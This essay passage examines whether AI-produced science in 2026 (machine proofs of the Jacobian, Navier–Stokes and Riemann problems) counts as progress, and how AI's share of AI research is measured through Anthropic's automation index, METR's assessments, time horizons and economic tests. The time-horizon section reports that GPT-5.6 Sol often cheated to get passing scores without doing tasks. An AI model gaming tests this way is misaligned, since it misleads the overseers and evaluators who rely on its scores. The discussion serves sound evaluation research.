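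A laptop is also universal, but it understands nothing without the right program. Deutsch agrees, and thought in 2011 that nobody knew how to write the program that makes people creative. His argument therefore also needs the claim that the human mind's way of forming ideas can reach every explanation.

He supported this claim with historical cases in which a small change made a system universal. For example, with a rule about their position, ten digits are enough to write any whole number. He believed human thought had made a similar jump, since people have explained things their ancestors never needed to understand, such as how stars shine. He also thought that declaring part of the world forever inexplicable to people was no better than believing in the supernatural.

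This is a good reason to be optimistic, but it is not a proof. We can show that the digits cover every number because we can describe the whole range of numbers, but nobody can list every explanation and check that people can reach them all. A problem whose explanation was beyond human reach would look just like one that nobody had solved yet. The linguist Noam Chomsky, by contrast, expected some problems to be beyond people, because people are animals and other animals have such limits. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Deutsch could answer that rats don't explain anything, so their failures are not evidence about the limits of creatures that do. Neither side can check its view against another species that explains things, because none is known.

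### When enough time is too much

Even if Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, limits of time and memory might still support most of Vinge's argument, because someone with sixty years to study cannot learn a theory that takes six hundred.

Most of a field could become opaque to people even if any researcher in it could understand any given result. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each of whom can master one new result a month, or 12,000 a year between them. If machines produce 12,000 results in the first year and double their output every year, they produce 384,000 in the sixth, of which people can master only about 3 per cent.

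Deutsch's best reply is that good explanations are short. A few lines of Newton's mechanics replaced pages of rules about the motions of the planets, so if machines explained their results well, people might still be able to understand the important ones. But at least in mathematics, some results may have no short explanation. The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman recalls in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard language of logic, whether it has a proof.

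Some short theorems have only very long proofs. If every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every string up to that length. If none of them was a proof, the statement would be unprovable. Church and Turing showed that no such procedure is possible, so some theorems must have no proof within the limit. The same reasoning works for any other limit that a computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether any theorem that people care about has only very long proofs, and a new concept or axiom can sometimes shorten a proof that seemed hopelessly long.

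Deutsch also expected people to use technology to increase their own thinking speed and memory, which is known as intelligence amplification. The people who then understood the new science might be partly machines.

### Science after the scientists

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys named this problem the "anthropocentric predicament", the question of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. He called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know everything relevant about how it reaches its result. It is *essentially* opaque if she could never know this, given the kind of creature she is. The clerk's theory of gravity may be opaque to her only until someone explains it, but the work of a strongly superhuman mind would be essentially opaque.

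Ted Chiang had already imagined such a science in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. The story is written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose minds a gene therapy altered before birth, now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists try to interpret this work by studying translations of it, taking metahuman devices apart, or observing metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editorial acknowledges the benefits of the new science and reassures its readers that the people who invented the therapy were no more intelligent than they are.

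In the story, science has advanced, but human scientists may not have. Whether this counts as progress depends on what progress is, and philosophers of science have four main accounts of it. Ilkka Niiniluoto bases progress on truth, Alexander Bird on knowledge, Larry Laudan on solving problems and Finnur Dellsén on understanding.

| Account | Science progresses when | A correct result that nobody grasps |
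|---|---|---|
| Niiniluoto | Accepted theories get closer to the truth | Progress, if people accept it |
| Bird | Knowledge accumulates | Progress, if people have good grounds to trust it |
| Laudan | Theories solve more problems, or more important ones | Progress, minus any new puzzles it creates |
| Dellsén | People grasp how to explain or predict more of the world | No progress yet |

Bird objected to the truth account that a community that believed in astrology might arrive at true theories by luck. He denied that this would be progress, because the community would not know that the theories were true. Trust in a machine can be better founded than such lucky beliefs, as trust in a thermometer is. Dellsén objected to Bird's own account that scientists could accumulate knowledge of accidental correlations without making progress, since the correlations would explain nothing.

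The accounts also need to specify whose beliefs or understanding should improve. If machines can understand, metahuman-style science might be progress on Dellsén's account too, though not for people. Dellsén argued in 2023 that science makes progress *for* those who receive its results, including doctors, engineers and the public. He also thought a result could count as progress before anyone had absorbed it, but only if it put people in a position to understand more, so a result that people could never absorb would not count.

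### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because a proof can be certain without being illuminating. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

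Appel and Haken understood the strategy of their proof, but nobody could check all the computer's cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Their confidence in this proof rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, as in an experimental science. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, whose colleagues come to trust him so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had much the same form.

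In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof of the four-colour theorem with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step. This made an error very unlikely, but it could not answer Tymoczko's objection to relying on a computer, since Coq is also a program. Mathematicians also rely on work by others that they haven't read themselves, but somebody has usually understood each part of it. Fifty years after the theorem was first proved, there is still no proof short enough for a person to check without a computer.

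### A counterexample found during a football match

Machines did much more of the thinking in 2026. In October, Jack Clark published his speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in *Import AI 477* (2026). He said that the Singularity had begun, and cited that year's mathematical results as part of his evidence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model produced one of those results, so he is not a neutral judge.

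That result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which Otto Keller proposed in 1939. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and produces another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the problem to Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final in July, after a friend brought it up. The model found a map of three variables that refutes the conjecture:

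F(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). The map cannot be undone, because you can't tell which of the three points the result came from. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the three points in a few minutes.

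Understanding why the map exists is much harder. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that it looked like "a massive miracle". For a map of this degree, the determinant could have as many as 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them have to cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has at most 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 between them, far too few to expect this by chance. But other mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically, and Tao published his own version, with fewer apparent coincidences, the day after Alpöge's announcement. The two-variable case remains open.

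Nobody understood the result at first, but within days people understood it fairly well. The machine had found an object that people had missed for 87 years, and once they had it, they could work out the reasons for it.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The next result was much harder to absorb. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, the system proved that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time.

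People chose the problem after hearing rumours that rivals had solved it, and they provided the computing. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* adds that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, as Coq did for Gonthier.

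The Lean code passed the check, and mathematicians generally believed the proof. But they learned very little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from them. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" because it did not separate the important parts from the routine ones. He expected it to be useful after serious rewriting.

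Klainerman doubted there was much to learn from the proof. It covers fluids under a specially designed outside force, which the Clay rules allow, and he thought the flows it constructs were highly unphysical and probably unstable. He also cited a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found discrepancies between the written argument and the Lean version. If they are right, the computer checked a slightly different proof from the one people are trying to read.

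In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result, with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had yet to release, and nobody outside the team had confirmed it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts them as 706 results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Neal McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were consistent, "not that I understood any of them". Studying all 722 manuscripts at one a week would take about fourteen years.

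This can be a problem even if people are able to understand every manuscript. Klainerman complained that AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can check them, and that people are left to find the ideas in them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a leading probabilist, said the release had "annihilated" his field. Others welcomed the new opportunities, and Klainerman himself hoped to use such a model to complete proofs and then develop their ideas into broader theories.

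### The Riemann hypothesis

In the most famous case, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies very tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note.

Levent Alpöge chose the approach and directed Claude to a simpler problem he already understood, and the model then "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest how long a chain of mathematical transformations should be. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links. He admitted that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make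 zero sense".

Within a day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and specialists had already examined that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Lean is not quite like Tymoczko's Simon, because people can understand the checker even if they cannot understand the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

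The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation, but the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that, for the moment, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that proof and understanding had become "two quite different things".

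The accounts of progress disagree about this case. On the truth account, the proof changed little, because mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had built many results on it. On Bird's account, the proof was a great advance because it turned a well-supported belief into knowledge. It also counts as progress on Laudan's account, because it solved a problem of the highest importance. On Dellsén's original account, it had achieved almost nothing by the end of November, because nobody could yet use it to explain anything about prime numbers.

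It is too early to say that no one *could* understand it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's work with Claude ran to over 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day. But Alpöge expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, has an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. If it works, people will be able to understand why the hypothesis is true even if they never understand Claude's proof. In November, the obstacle was that the proof was too long and disordered for people's time and memory. There was no sign that it required a kind of thinking that people can't do.

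### Can progress continue without understanding?

Klainerman argues that understanding matters because it leads to further discoveries. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory transformed algebra. If mathematicians had stopped at Abel's result, they would have answered one old question but had little to build on.

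This is a strong argument for understanding, but less clearly for *human* understanding. If a machine found the idea that Galois found, other machines could build on it whether or not people understood it. Klainerman doubts that AI can invent such concepts, and the 2026 results do not refute him, since they all answer questions that people had already asked. Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for finding a proof first and more for digesting it, so that each result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Digesting proofs would then be an important job for people as long as machines were worse at it. If machines also became better at explaining and at judging which ideas matter, people would still want explanations, but mathematical progress would no longer depend on people having them.

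Outside mathematics, people have often benefited from discoveries before they understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. They could trust it because they could see that it lowered patients' fevers. An AI could design a drug that no human understood, and a clinical trial could show whether it worked. But a trial covers only certain patients for a limited time, and doctors who didn't know the mechanism would find it harder to foresee a danger that appeared after twenty years. An AI might predict the danger from the mechanism, but doctors would then have to decide whether to trust a warning they could not check.

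## Can the handover be measured?

A clinical trial or a proof checker can show whether one result from a machine is right. To find out how much of science machines have taken over, people have tried estimating how much of the work AI does, testing what AI systems can do, and looking for effects in the economy.

### How much of the work does AI do?

The most detailed figures come from AI companies and mostly concern code. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

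Research involves much more than writing code, so Anthropic proposed a broader measure in September 2026, which it described in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

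- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use with no human involvement.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

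*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. If Claude tends to overrate its own work, the index is too high. If Anthropic uses a new model as the judge, the index could change even though the work has not. People could check for both problems by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

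An index with a threshold can also rise much faster than the contribution it is meant to track. Suppose "leads" means doing more than half of a task, and that in a quarter of all tasks AI's share of the work grows from 48 to 52 per cent. The index jumps from 0 to 25 per cent, while AI's share of the total work rises by one percentage point. Anthropic's increase may reflect a much larger change, but the index alone cannot show how large.

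The word "leads" could also mislead. Someone who leads a research project normally chooses its aims, but at AL4 a person still writes the prompt and supervises. The 26 per cent figure is therefore evidence about AI's share of the work, not about who directs the work or whether it could continue without people. AL5 comes closer to addressing both questions, and Anthropic's figure for that level is zero.

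### Why the pace need not double

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, also came out in September. It reports that the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, because the remaining work still takes time. The table shows an invented project that used to take 100 days.

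| Part of the project | Days before | Speed-up | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads | 26 | 10 times | 2.6 |
| AI collaborates | 65 | 1.25 times | 52 |
| Little or no AI | 9 | None | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 1.6 times | 63.6 |

Even if AI did its 26 days' work instantly, the project would still take 61 days. This is Amdahl's law, the arithmetic behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit. As Claude wrote more code, people could not keep up with reviewing it, and review became the slowest step.

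A large increase in code can also overstate the increase in research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled the difference in a post, and a comment under it gives a simple case. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, they can at most double their useful output of code, however fast coding becomes. If a company's code output grows much more than that, staff are probably writing code that was not worth writing before. Another comment describes a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

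Burtsev suggests measuring "operational closure", the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives the whole development process and improves the next system. This fraction can be high even when people do much of the work, if they can check and use AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly automated laboratory if most of the results fail their tests. An automation index could therefore rise while AI's contribution to the next model stayed the same.

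Work also takes time to affect the pace of progress. Work that Claude led in August may go into a model finished months later, and the pace of progress in September reflects work that people and earlier models had already done.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November METR published a newer and more independent estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the main result quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

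METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so with AI's contribution alone Anthropic would have progressed roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. Using the ends of the confidence interval for the acceleration gives 1.4 and 2.4.

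The system card's conclusion that AI had not doubled the pace therefore fits METR's central figures, but the opposite conclusion might fit them too. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

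The estimates rose quickly that autumn, partly because they covered different models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the speed-up from all causes was 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 times in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who could see only the public models might reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its pace had not lastingly changed.

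More access would not fix every weakness in the index. METR warned that it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and that progress before October 2025, the baseline period, may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 per cent faster than that baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6. The acceleration could also soon increase if AI takes over more kinds of research task.

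Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

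In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone may remember the one task that AI did in minutes and forget the afternoon spent waiting for an experiment. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had found such answers poorly calibrated.

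### How long a task can AI complete?

Tests of ability avoid the problem of dividing credit between humans and AI, because the AI system works alone. But they soon become too easy. Stanford HAI (2026) found that AI systems reach top scores within months on tests that their designers had expected to be challenging for years. Scores on the next, harder test cannot extend the old trend, because the two tests have different units.

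METR's time horizon gets round this by converting difficulty into human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built it. The researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. One has 66 short steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and another includes research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. They estimated how long a skilled person needs for each task and recorded which ones each AI system completed. They then fitted a curve of this form:

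chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The horizon therefore measures the length of human work, not how long the machine runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this when it says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

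The choice of 50 per cent matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but that at 80 per cent success it was only 27 minutes. These figures give an s of about 0.58. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the horizon at 99 per cent success would be about seven seconds. A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful when someone can easily check the result and try again, but it is much less useful for a research project with fifty steps, each dependent on the one before.

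In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model often cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person a day, and it succeeds without cheating in 30, cheats in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

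| How to count cheating | Success rate | A day's work is |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | Beyond the horizon |
| Leave those attempts out | 50% | Exactly at the horizon |
| As success | 70% | Within the horizon |

Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest horizon. This is the best choice for estimating how much research the model can do today, because a faked experiment is useless. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating means assuming the model would have succeeded as often on those tasks as on the others, although it may have cheated mainly on the ones it found hardest. If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures how good the model is at satisfying the scorer.

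The two larger figures are also extrapolations. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks tested. Even reliable figures would leave out choosing the task and deciding what counts as success, which people have already done in each test. Those parts of research matter most to the question of who directs it.

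### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of AI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by exploring. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

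The software around a model, often called its harness, passes it information and carries out its actions. The harness may also control which of its earlier moves the model can still access. In a long game, a model without a record of what it has tried will keep testing the same ideas. OpenAI's features help manage that record, so much of the difference between the two scores may come from memory rather than reasoning.

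ARC Prize uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models, because every model gets the same software. The higher score may be more relevant to whether machines could take over a piece of research, since a laboratory would use the best software it could get. But the maker's software might suit the games better than it suits research. Comparing the two scores with the previous year's results would also mix up progress in the model with progress in the software around it.

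### Would the economy show it?

If machines took over a large part of progress, the effects should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for. He defined the singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He argued that whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour.

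The two formulas for a laboratory's output, √(human work × machine work) and human work + machine work, show why. Economists usually assume that in a competitive market each input earns what it adds to output. Under the first formula, people then always earn half of the total, however much work machines do. Under the second, with 1 unit of human work and 100 of machine work, people earn about 1 per cent. Capital's share of income, unlike a count of tasks, is therefore evidence about whether output depends on people. If that share keeps rising, machines are replacing people and not just helping them.

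Nordhaus looked for several such signs, mainly in American data.

| Sign | Why a singularity should produce it | Did he find it? |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on goods that are getting cheaper fast | The fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Better technology would yield more from the same inputs | No |
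| Capital's share of income rises | Machines would replace workers | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The economy would need many more machines to replace labour | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Improving technology would make machines cheaper | No |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | The fastest-improving kind would set the pace | Yes, slowly |

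Most of the tests were negative. Where the trend did move toward a singularity, it was so slow that extending it put the event about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

His data end before the AI investment of the mid-2020s. Someone repeating the tests now would probably see a change in the last sign before the others, because companies have been buying so many chips and data centres. But companies buy these partly in the hope that AI will replace labour, so the purchases cannot show that it does. The first three signs would be better evidence, although a rise in capital's share can have other causes, such as weaker competition.

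Economic tests are also slow and broad. If machines proved every new theorem, productivity statistics would hardly change, since mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce. A drug that an AI designs this year may not reach patients for a decade. The tests could therefore miss a handover in one science for a long time, though they seem less likely to miss one across the whole economy.

### When the scale creates the infinity

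Even a well-measured quantity can rise to infinity without anything dramatic happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system whose failure rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over ten years. Its reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right, rises steadily from 0% to 100%. Over the same period, its mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure equal to 1 divided by the failure rate, rises to infinity.

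| Year | Failure rate | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.01 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.99 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | Infinite |

Anyone who plotted reliability would see a straight line that ends at 100 per cent. Anyone who plotted the mean time between failures would see a finite-time singularity. If X is that mean time, its growth rate works out as

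dX/dt = 0.1 × X²

This is the equation for the growth of knowledge with φ equal to 2, the case in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The system improves by the same amount every year, with no feedback loop, but a researcher with only these figures would find that they fit a model of explosive growth perfectly.

Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity disappears in other coordinates, while the one at the centre remains.

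Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. If X becomes infinite after ten years, so does its logarithm, although the logarithm grows much more slowly. People who disagree about whether to use a logarithmic scale can therefore still agree about whether there is a singularity. The singularity disappears only on a scale that has a maximum, such as a percentage. It then matters whether the maximum reflects a real limit, as perfect reliability does, or just the end of a particular test, because a model that scores 100 per cent may still be improving explosively at things the test leaves out.

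METR's time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's test perfectly, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. The choice of scale can also make a finite improvement look much larger. If the ARC-AGI-3 scores were simple success rates, for example, Astra's better software would make it 1.6 times as successful, but would lengthen its mean time between failures from under 3 games to 1,000.

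### The view from inside and outside

Marcus Hutter, who helped to devise the formula for universal intelligence, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that what people would observe depends on whether they are inside or outside the accelerating society. He imagined a society of minds that run on computers, live in a simulated world and keep making their computers faster. Outsiders would see the society speed up. The insiders' thoughts and surroundings would speed up together, so a day would seem as long to them as before, and they would notice only the outside world slowing down.

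Yudkowsky's series of doublings reaches infinite speed after four calendar years, but by the insiders' own clock, their speed grows exponentially and is finite at every date. The singularity depends on which clock the observer uses, much as the earlier one depended on the scale used for mistakes.

Hutter also doubted that outsiders could follow what was happening for long. If the society ran a million times faster than people, a year of its history would pass in about 32 seconds. Its messages might look like random noise, because more efficient compression leaves fewer visible patterns in data. Outsiders might mainly see the computers spreading and using more resources, and be unable to tell whether the minds inside were becoming more intelligent.

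Insiders would also have trouble measuring their progress if everyone became more intelligent at the same rate, because nobody would pull ahead of their neighbours. They could solve this by keeping an old system for comparison, as AI researchers do when they compare a new model with last year's. Outsiders could also judge the society by anything it sent out, such as a working drug. Hutter's argument is therefore strongest for a society that sends nothing out, but people who expect a handover usually expect its products to transform the human world.

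### Who discovered the enzyme system?

For actual discoveries, the hardest problem is often deciding who made them. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute under the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

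Knowing whether the group came first would not establish how much Claude contributed. Claude might have relied on the group's findings or reached the same result from other evidence. Records of its work could show which information it used. Anthropic could also give the same model only material from before the group shared anything, and see whether it found the system again. A successful repeat would show that Claude could have made the discovery without the group's findings, though not that it did so the first time.

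Even complete records might not be enough to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group working alone has a 30 per cent chance of making a discovery within a year, that an AI system alone also has a 30 per cent chance, and that together they have a 90 per cent chance. Removing either one lowers the chance by 60 points, so crediting each with the difference it makes gives out 120 points when there are only 90 to divide. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, averages each one's contribution over the two orders in which they could have joined, and gives each 45 points. These shares add up to 90, but someone still has to estimate all three chances, and there is little evidence to base the estimates on when a discovery happens only once.

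As with Lanier's translators, the result also depends on how far back the count goes. Someone who looked only at the final session with Claude might rate the discovery as AI-led, but someone who looked at all four years of research could see a human project that used AI near the end.

### Can poor measures still agree?

Defenders of the handover can reply that a quantity may be real even when every measure of it is poor. Temperature was real even though early thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between their fixed points. Agreement between independent measurements can also give scientists good reason to believe in something. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin had collected about a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, drawn from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The estimates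 roughly agreed, which helped convince doubters that atoms exist.

This is a strong reply. AI's share of code, Anthropic's automation index, METR's time horizons and the capability index all rose between 2025 and 2026, and the faults in each are not a good reason to think nothing was happening. But the agreement among Perrin's measurements was impressive because they could go wrong in unrelated ways. The four AI measures are less independent, since Anthropic supplied the data for three of them, and the time horizons and the capability index both rely heavily on tasks that are easy to check. If AI is improving much faster at such tasks than at the rest of research, both will overstate its progress.

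Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared test results with more independent evidence from revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing. If algorithms improve faster than companies can add chips, each chip becomes more valuable, so its price should rise. Buyers and sellers set that price, so it doesn't depend on an AI grading its own work, but it could also rise because more people want chatbots. Todd found that prices might have been rising, but he thought AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

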